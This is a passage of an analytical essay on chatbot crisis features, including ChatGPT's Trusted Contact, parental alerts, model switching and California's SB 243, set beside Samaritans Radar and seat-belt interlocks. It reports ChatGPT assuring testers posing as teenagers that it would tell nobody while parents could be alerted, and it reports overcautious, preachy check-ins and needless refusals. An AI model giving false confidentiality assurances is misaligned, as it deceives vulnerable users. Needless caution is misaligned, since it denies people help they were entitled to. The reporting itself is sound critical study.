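The rules have changed slightly since May 2026. OpenAI's launch post said that talk of self-harm could lead to a notice. The current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers to suicide instead and adds WhatsApp to the ways of reaching the contact. It is unclear whether OpenAI narrowed the trigger or only changed the wording. If the trigger is narrower, someone who talks about hurting themselves without wanting to die may no longer set it off. OpenAI also promises that no reviewer will see a conversation for this purpose unless the user has received the warning first.

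That warning gives the user a chance to speak to the contact before a stranger does, but it also leaves time to remove the contact. Users can do this in settings at any time, and the contact then receives a brief message about the removal. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing someone during a review would stop the notice. To correct a contact's phone number, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the user has to remove the contact and add them again, and the feature stays inactive until the contact accepts a second invitation.

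The contact then has to decide what to do, with very little information. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* recommends talking to the user calmly and directly, and asking plainly about suicide. If the user doesn't answer, the contact should try another way of reaching them or ask someone else to check. If there may be immediate danger, the contact should call emergency services.

This is sensible advice, but a contact who gets the notice can't tell whether their friend described a plan for that night or a passing thought. If the friend doesn't answer the phone, the contact might well call the police. Leaving out the chat protects the user's privacy, but the contact must then make the hard decision of how to respond while knowing less than the reviewers do. OpenAI could let users agree in advance to a notice that also states how urgent the reviewers think the situation is.

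### What the reviewers add

Suppose human reviewers check everyone the detector flagged in the earlier example, keeping 90% of the correct flags and rejecting 95% of the false ones.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Kept by the reviewers | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The list consists mostly of false alarms, and review removes enough of them that most of the people left on it are in crisis. But the reviewers also wrongly dismiss 135 people in crisis, which raises the number the system misses from 150 to 285 of the 1,500.

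The result depends heavily on how well reviewers recognise false alarms. If they rejected 90% of them instead of 95%, only 55% of the alerts would be right. Even 90% may be optimistic, since clinicians in the VERA-MH trial often disagreed with the designers about how much danger a simulated user was in. The reviewers also judge the same text as the detector, so both could mistake a novelist's convincing first-person confession for a real one.

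An alert that is 71% likely to be right falls short of the 78% threshold from the earlier table of utilities, which assumed that a needless alert was very harmful, with a value of 0.2. Consent can justify an alert on weaker evidence, because someone who chose the contact and agreed to the arrangement may find a mistaken notice merely embarrassing. If a needless alert were worth 0.5 instead, the threshold would be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%, and the average alert would pass it.

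Human review also takes a lot of work. Reviewing the 11,335 flags at five minutes each would take about 945 hours a week, or 24 full-time reviewers for every million users. A service with a billion weekly users would need about 24,000 reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it must be reviewing a far smaller share of conversations, either because few users have a contact or because its threshold is much stricter than the one in the example.

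### A setting few people may find

Rhitu Chatterjee's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (NPR, September 2026) examines how people learn about Trusted Contact. Chatterjee already used ChatGPT but had never seen a prompt about the feature, and neither had an editor or several other users. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When the colleague asked about it aloud, ChatGPT at first didn't recognise the feature and suggested it might belong to another app.

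OpenAI said its Trusted Contact feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations, so ChatGPT might have answered better in text. It also told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That could be too late, because the feature doesn't work until the other person accepts.

Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who wants chatbots to connect users with other people, tried the setup and found it quite simple, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, would ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. Similarly, a doctor's receptionist asks every patient for an emergency contact, and few patients think the question implies something about their health.

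OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It does not appear to have published how many notices it has sent, how many were mistaken or what happened to the users afterwards.

Adoption limits what the feature can achieve. If 5% of the 1,500 people in crisis in the example had an active contact, the system would send notices about only 61 of them. Perfect detection and review would raise that to 75, while doubling adoption would raise it to about 122. OpenAI could probably help more people by asking every new user to name a contact than by improving its classifier.

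The people who enrol may also be those who need it least. Whiteside's organisation ran focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. Participants liked the idea of choosing someone while thinking clearly, but they already belonged to support groups. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant, because people seriously considering suicide tend to see themselves as a burden.

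### Would it have helped Sophie Rottenberg?

Sophie Rottenberg moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, in the autumn of 2024. They found her a therapist and consulted doctors about her physical symptoms. Her father studies depression at Cornell University and has had it himself. Her parents knew that she was anxious and, by late November, depressed, but she confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT. She died in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop.

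ChatGPT had advised Rottenberg to seek professional help and contact 988, but as Whiteside told NPR, it never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, the people around her would have seen more of her distress. Nobody can test this, but Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of her condition, and people hid suicidal thoughts from their families long before chatbots existed.

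The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on Reiley being right about that. Two people who were willing and unusually well placed to help lived in the same house. They lacked only information that a company's computers already held, and a single sentence of it might have been enough.

Trusted Contact came out 15 months after her death. Had it existed earlier, ChatGPT would probably have detected the risk, since she told it outright that she was having suicidal thoughts, and her parents would almost certainly have acted on a notice. But she would first have had to name a contact, most likely one of the people she was hiding her despair from.

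She would have been most likely to enroll before she became so unwell. She also used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications, and a routine request for an emergency contact might have seemed harmless then. A setting she had to find herself probably would not have helped. Even after naming a contact, she could have removed them or opened another account. Wilcox also points out this gap, and worries that a friend who doesn't accept the invitation could add to the user's distress.

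Wilcox would like a person trained in suicide prevention to join the conversation and ask what is going on. This would reach users who have nobody to name, and it wouldn't require them to plan ahead. But it would need far more skilled staff than a brief review of each flag, and some users might leave as soon as a stranger appeared.

Rottenberg's case is also unusually favourable to disclosure because her family was loving and close by. When someone close to the user helped set off the crisis, as was often true in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, alerting the wrong relative could make things worse.

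### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less choice about who hears of a crisis. OpenAI announced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if trained reviewers saw signs of acute distress. It accepted that some alerts would be mistaken but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. This went further than its August 2025 policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police.

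The teenager has to accept the link and can end it at any time, but ending it sends the parent a message. Alerts are on by default. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now also lists disordered eating and the deactivation of an account over conversations about violence as reasons for an alert. As with Trusted Contact, parents don't see the chat. But OpenAI's description doesn't mention warning the teenager before an alert is sent, so the teenager may have no chance to explain a misunderstanding or speak to the parent first.

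Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, tested whether the alerts arrive. Its staff created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as four teenagers in crisis and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that none of these conversations produced an alert.

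OpenAI sent four alerts about two accounts in separate tests that ran for weeks. The first account was tested before OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026. One alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure on that account, and the other came three days after it. The second account was tested after the launch, and both alerts came within an hour of the tests on the relevant topics. Neither showed when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI sent no more alerts as the teenager kept writing about the same subjects.

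According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited long enough for the new links to become active, which the company says can take up to a few hours. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes the company as saying it uses this time to check the parent's identity, to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to alerting parents in under an hour once the link is active.

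The delay explains only part of the result. Some test accounts had been actively linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts, though Common Sense Media doesn't say how many. Its staff concluded that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. They may be right, but the age of the link or the type of plan could also matter. The accounts that produced alerts had much older links and were on paid plans, while the new accounts were free.

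The figure of two alerts for 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it is. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, but a parent who received 251 alerts would soon stop reading them. One immediate alert per crisis, with another if the danger grew, would be about right. By that standard, an hour of explicit talk about suicide with no alert is still a serious failure. Common Sense Media reports that mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures.

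Common Sense Media did not oppose the alerts at first. Robbie Torney, one of its directors, called parental controls a good starting point when OpenAI launched them. The organisation's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that its testing institute takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it assesses.

One of its four fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure, yet alerting the father might have put a real child in danger. A reviewer would need someone else to notify, such as a different relative or a child protection service. OpenAI lets each teenager link to only one parent or guardian.

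### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free tool that scanned the tweets of people whom a subscriber followed (Samaritans, 2014). When a tweet contained certain words or phrases, the tool emailed the subscriber a link to it and advice on offering support, without the consent of the person who had written it. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's call for help.

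The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this, and Radar didn't notify them. Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication* quotes the charity's defence that subscribers could see the tweets anyway. This was true, but most tweets go unnoticed, and Radar picked out the ones in which someone seemed most vulnerable and sent them to the subscriber's inbox.

Samaritans Radar also sent its alerts to anyone who signed up. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* faults the designers for assuming that people who follow someone on Twitter are that person's friends. A bully could use the tool to find out when a victim was at their lowest. After protests, many of them from Twitter users with mental health problems, Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after launch. It apologised a week later and closed the tool for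 good in March 2015.

Both sides claimed to be protecting open conversation. A Samaritans director had argued that ignoring distress online could lead people to hide it, while critics feared that people would censor their tweets if they knew Radar was scanning them. Radar's nine-day run was too short to show who was right. Samaritans then deleted all the data, so nobody can count the false alarms now.

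Trusted Contact lets the person at risk choose who receives alerts. This reverses Radar's worst feature, which let recipients choose whom to watch. Parental alerts fall somewhere in between, since a 13-year-old can refuse the link in principle but may not feel able to refuse a parent.

### Facebook and the police

In 2017, Facebook began using machine learning to look for signs of suicide risk, including worried comments from friends, in posts and live videos. Trained reviewers checked what the software flagged and could show the person sources of support or, if the danger seemed immediate, contact local emergency services. Users could not opt out, and Facebook did not run the system in the European Union, which has stricter privacy law.

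In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. Facebook does not appear to have published how many of them were in danger, how many didn't want the visit, or what happened to them afterwards. The figure is good evidence that a company can run such a programme on a large scale, but not that the programme saves lives.

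Facebook had a reason to act that doesn't apply to a private chat, which was to protect other users. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a review of earlier studies, notes that people may announce a suicide to a large audience, and that live videos can harm those who watch. Friends who see a post can also help by calling the person or reporting the post, whereas there may be no one else who sees a conversation with a chatbot.

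OpenAI contacts the police about some users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's figure and notes that OpenAI gave nothing to compare it with. These referrals appear to concern threats of violence rather than suicide.

When the police receive a report about someone at risk of suicide, they usually make a welfare check, visiting the person to see whether they are safe. Some of these visits end in violence. The Washington Post counted fatal shootings by police in the United States from 2015 to 2024, and roughly one in five of the people killed had a known mental illness. The count doesn't show how risky welfare checks are, because it includes many other kinds of encounter and there seems to be no national total of checks. Most visits presumably end without violence, but a person may still find it humiliating to have officers at the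 door or to be taken to hospital against their will.

The Koko trial found that fear of the police also keeps some people from seeking help. If the company in the example sent police to everyone its reviewers flagged, officers would visit 499 people a week who were not in crisis for every million users, which would be indefensible. But when someone has already begun an attempt, an ambulance may be the only thing that can save them, and the risks of a visit matter much less.

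A friend has advantages over the police in less urgent cases. The friend probably knows where the user lives, which the company may not know, and can phone before anyone visits. But a friend who panics may call the police, so a system that notifies only friends will still cause some welfare checks.

### Whether people will hide their thoughts

Even accurate alerts could do harm, because people who know about them may stop telling the chatbot that they are suicidal. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens. The indirect evidence is worrying, since people in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues often turned to a chatbot because they feared being judged.

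Suppose, in the example, that everyone has a contact and that 20% of people in crisis hide it completely because of this. The detector then flags 1,080 of them instead of 1,350, so 270 people miss out on a question or offer of help. Reviewers send alerts about 972 of those flagged. With the earlier utilities, a needed question is worth 0.8 and an alert adds another 0.2. Losing those questions removes 216 units of benefit (270 × 0.8), while the alerts add only about 194 (972 × 0.2). In this example, alerts do more harm than good once about 18% of people in crisis hide it, even without counting false alarms.

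That break-even point would be higher if an alert helped much more than a question, as it might have for Rottenberg. It also holds only if the alerts cover everybody. Someone who has never set up a Trusted Contact has little reason to fear an alert, and anyone who did set one up wanted another person to know. Concealment is probably a greater danger with parental alerts and police referrals, which are harder to refuse.

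A company could test whether naming a contact leads users to hide suicidal thoughts by inviting a random half of its new users to name one. If that half later mentioned suicidal thoughts less often than the other half, concealment would be a likely explanation, although some users might be getting more support. Comparing people who chose to enrol with people who didn't would be much less informative, because the two groups probably differed in openness to begin with.

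Not telling users about the alerts would keep some of them from hiding a crisis, but only until they found out. Torney says that ChatGPT told testers posing as teenagers that it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations, even though OpenAI may alert a parent. A teenager who confides because of that promise has good reason never to confide in a chatbot again if their mother then gets a text message. Before a teenager describes a crisis, ChatGPT should explain who might be told about it, even if some teenagers then say less.

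## How much control the user has

Users who know that ChatGPT may show a helpline card or alert a parent may still be unable to stop either. But more control isn't always safer, because someone who turns off a check-in while they are well may need it later.

### Five amounts of control

| Control | Example | Who benefits | Who is left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in advance | Naming a Trusted Contact | People who know they have bad periods | People who never expected a crisis |
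| Adjusting sensitivity | Lumière's "bother me less" slider | People whose work or humour looks alarming | People who turn it down and later show only subtle signs |
| Dismissing one check-in | Closing Claude's helpline banner | Anyone who gets a false alarm | People who close it out of habit or shame |
| Switching a type off | Turning off the Office Assistant | People who keep getting the same false alarm | People whose first crisis comes years later |
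| No choice | ChatGPT's switch to another model | People who would refuse help they need | People who leave for a chatbot with fewer safeguards |

Every helpline card should have a close button, because closing one card doesn't stop later ones from appearing. An off switch is riskier, but it could prevent many false alarms. In the earlier example, 2% of users got 80% of the false alarms because of lasting features of their lives, such as writing horror stories. Suppose they all switched the card off and were in crisis as often as everyone else. For every million users, weekly false alarms would fall from 9,985 to about 2,000, and the system would lose only 27 of its 1,350 correct flags. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 12% to 40%.

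If those users were in crisis five times as often as average, the system would lose 135 correct flags, which is much harder to accept. A company could reduce the loss by having the off switch expire after a few months. It could also keep showing the card when a user clearly states intent, and explain this exception next to the switch.

### Cars that would not start

In the early 1970s, only 12% to 15% of Americans wore seat belts, although a belt cuts the risk of dying in a car crash by about 45%. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responded. From 1972, most new cars had a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or fastening it behind them. NHTSA then required 1974 models to have an "interlock" that stopped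 the engine from starting until everyone in front had buckled up.

The interlock worked well at first. Observers in six areas found that 59% of drivers of 1974 models wore a belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 models. But many people later disconnected or bypassed it, and belt use in these cars fell.

NHTSA had some warning of this. Before the requirement took effect, the agency had paid for only one study comparing the systems, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on about 50% with a reminder alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

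TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that angry letters from motorists had impressed members of the House, who voted 339 to 49 to end the seat-belt interlock requirement. In October 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The agency instead required a chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

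The protection was right, but it took the wrong form. American seat belt use later rose from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002, and the Transportation Research Board attributes most of that rise to state laws and well-publicised enforcement. Americans also came to accept much longer warnings. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) reports that about 93% of 2022 models sounded a warning for at least 90 seconds, although the law required only four.

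Congress lifted the eight-second limit in 2012, and NHTSA's 2025 rule requires an alarm that continues in a moving car until the people in front buckle up. NHTSA has since given manufacturers until September 2028 to comply. Attitudes changed partly because belts became more comfortable and wearing them became a habit, so a better warning might not have saved the policy in 1974. But because of one hated design, the agency could not require a useful one for 38 years. Legislators could react the same way to an intrusive AI check-in.

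Check-ins may cause more resentment than the seat belt interlock did, because they are wrong more often. The sensors in 1974 cars were unreliable, but most drivers who couldn't start their car really hadn't buckled up, and they could fix this in seconds. If a detector wrongly flags a novelist, the novelist has no similar way to clear the flag.

### When ChatGPT switched models

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that the company would soon move some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, paying users noticed that some replies came from a model they hadn't chosen. Many of them preferred GPT-4o, an older model whose style they liked.

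Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models for single messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that this went beyond acute distress. The September announcement had mentioned distress only as an example, so OpenAI hadn't strictly broken its word, but few readers would have expected a switch over any emotional topic.

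Users complained that they could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who called the model menu "basically UI theater". In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying user asked whether OpenAI would let people opt out or lock a chat to one model. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the new safeguards, but others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

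Some of the people who objected were writing fiction. Diana (2025), in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, described how scenes about a character's guilt became shorter and flatter after two or three replies. Diana didn't record which model wrote each reply, so the examples can't show that the switching caused the change. Other users in the thread suspected that OpenAI was saving money, while one defended the company because GPT-4o had encouraged people's delusions.

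The thread also shows how hard it was to find out which model had replied. Turley had said ChatGPT would tell users if they asked. But a user quoted an OpenAI help page warning that such answers could be wrong and telling people to rely on a "Used GPT-5" label instead. Another user said the phone app didn't show the label, and on a computer it appeared only when the user pointed at a tiny icon.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, on 3 October to handle distress better. It also began sending messages that showed distress to this model instead of to a reasoning model. This shortened the wait but didn't give users a choice. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The notes through May 2026 mention no way to opt out of the switching.

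OpenAI was more responsive to complaints about tone. In March 2026, its *GPT-5.3 Instant* acknowledged that the previous version could seem "overly cautious or preachy", and promised fewer needless refusals and disclaimers. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reported that people who only wanted information felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT told them to take a breath, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. Telling them to take a breath was a kind of check-in, since the chatbot had wrongly inferred distress and tried to relieve it.

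The switching itself is harder to judge than the interlock. Moving a user with psychosis to a newer model was probably right, because GPT-4o handled delusions poorly in the tests described earlier. There is much less reason to move everyone who writes about guilt, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of the switched messages came from people in distress.

Complaints aren't enough to answer the question either. A novelist can complain when a scene goes flat, but someone in crisis who gets a safer reply never sees what the other model would have written, so they can't compare the two.

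OpenAI carried out the switching poorly in any case. It could have shown a clear label on every device, with the reason for the switch and a button to return to the model the user had chosen. It could have withheld the button only when the signs of danger were strong.

### Does a crisis suspend autonomy?

Users who wanted to choose their own model were objecting to paternalism, which philosophers divide into two kinds. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice may not be voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed or psychotic. John Stuart Mill gives the classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the person knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, Mill thinks the bystander should usually only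 warn them. Hard paternalism would allow the bystander to stop them even then, for their own good.

Seat belts show the practical difference. The Transportation Research Board describes a survey in which about a fifth of drivers wore a belt only some or most of the time, often because they forgot or were making a short trip. Many of these drivers say they would want to be wearing one in a crash, so a reminder helps them do what they already want. Another 4% rarely or never wore one, some because they resented being told to. The interlock overrode their choice too, which is hard paternalism.

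Joel Feinberg, who developed the theory of soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986), also allows interfering briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. This is a good reason to ask a caring question, which interferes very little and may reveal whether the user is in danger. It doesn't justify alerting a relative after the user has convincingly explained that the passage is part of a novel.

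Many people with suicidal thoughts can still decide whom to tell and what help to accept, so a crisis often leaves users able to make their own decisions. People who favour stronger responses sometimes argue that a crisis suspends autonomy, leaving no real choice to respect. That can be true only if the user is in crisis and the crisis has left them unable to make the decision in question. Only 12% of the people flagged in the earlier example were in crisis.

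If half of those in crisis can't make such decisions, the argument that autonomy is suspended applies to only 675 of the 11,335 people flagged each week, or 6%. Human review cuts the list to 1,714 people, of whom 607 (about 35%) can't make such decisions, so most of those left on the list could still decide for themselves.

The argument for overriding a user's choice is stronger when a suicide attempt is under way or the user has lost touch with reality. A suicidal crisis can pass within hours, but death would take away every later choice. This supports brief interference when the evidence is strong, but not letting a company overrule everyone who sounds desperate.

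Letting users choose in advance avoids some of this conflict, because they decide while they are well. A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which a person with a mental illness states which treatments they would accept in a future crisis and often names someone to speak for them. Some people want the directive to bind them even if they object during the crisis. Philosophers call such a binding directive a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

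A user's wishes can change, which makes it hard to decide which ones to follow. Suppose a man asks a chatbot in July to message his sister if he ever seems suicidal, whatever he says at the time. In December he writes something dark, and when the chatbot mentions his sister, he tells it not to contact her. There is a strong case for following the July instruction if he is in crisis, but for following the December one if he is writing a song or has fallen out with his sister. A binding instruction can therefore be trusted only as far as the detector and reviewers that decide when it applies.

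Trusted Contact isn't binding in this way, since the user can remove the contact at any time. OpenAI could let users choose in advance to have any removal take effect a day later. Those users would still need a way to remove someone immediately, because a contact can become abusive.

### What the law requires

State laws now limit how much control some companies can give their users. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), and New York's law on AI companions both require a plan for responding to suicidal users.

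| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | For all users; must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | For all users; must include reasonable efforts to detect such expressions, and a referral |
| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | At least every three hours for users the company knows are minors, with a suggestion to take a break | At the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours, for all users |
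| Enforcement | An injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California also requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required reminders every three hours for everyone. Adults in California can therefore talk to a chatbot for longer than adults in New York without being interrupted by a reminder.

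Both laws cover chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. California exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. A general assistant that remembers its users and talks about their feelings may well be covered, even if most people use it for work. Part of New York's definition is asking unprompted emotional questions, so a caring check-in could help bring a chatbot under the law.

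The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as one of a growing number of such measures. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that also require crisis protocols.

SB 243 makes no exception to the crisis referral for fiction or for users who have asked not to see it. A card that the user can close seems compatible with the law because the referral has already appeared, but letting the user turn off referrals permanently would be legally risky. The three-hour reminder must be on "by default", which suggests that someone may turn it off, but the law doesn't specify whether that could be the child, a parent or only the company.

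The law also gives companies a reason to show too many cards. Someone harmed by a missing referral can sue under SB 243, but a needless referral breaks no rule. A company that considers only its legal risk would treat needless cards as harmless, so it would have reason to set its action threshold to zero and show the card to everyone.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish the data. For every million users, the detector in the example would produce about 589,000 referrals a year. If its false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, it would reach as many people in crisis with only about 122,000 referrals. Anyone who judged protection by the number of referrals would prefer the worse detector. The law allows the report to include only listed items, such as the company's protocols, and the list doesn't include how many referrals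 were correct or led to help. A company would have to publish those figures separately.

### Whom the warnings protect

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him harmful information. OpenAI published its post about ChatGPT's safeguards the same day. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November, four of them over deaths by suicide.

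OpenAI denied in court that it had caused Raine's death. It argued that he had violated its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also stated that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content. If both sides' figures are right, the software repeatedly detected the danger and ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to help. But the conversations continued, and OpenAI told nobody who could have stepped in. The company's lawyers can use a count of referrals in its defense even if the user never followed one.

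This is the best evidence for the charge that warnings protect the company more than the user. Kaveladze and colleagues made a similar argument about standard refusals, and the incentives in SB 243 also support the charge. Samaa TV's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's annoying calm down tone* links ChatGPT's cautious tone to the lawsuits but offers little evidence of OpenAI's motives.

Other evidence doesn't fit the charge. OpenAI made ChatGPT less cautious in March 2026, although more caution might have looked safer in court. Trusted Contact also creates legal risk, because a family could sue if OpenAI failed to send an alert. And a warning can help people even if a company added it out of fear of lawsuits. The charge therefore seems right about only some warnings.

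A company's motive matters less than what it does after adding a warning. A helpline card has a chance of helping users if the company measures whether they use it and changes it when they don't. A company that only records that the card appeared may keep showing it even if it doesn't help. This happened with the eight-second seat-belt chime, which carmakers kept fitting because the law required it, for decades after the Phoenix study found that it didn't work.
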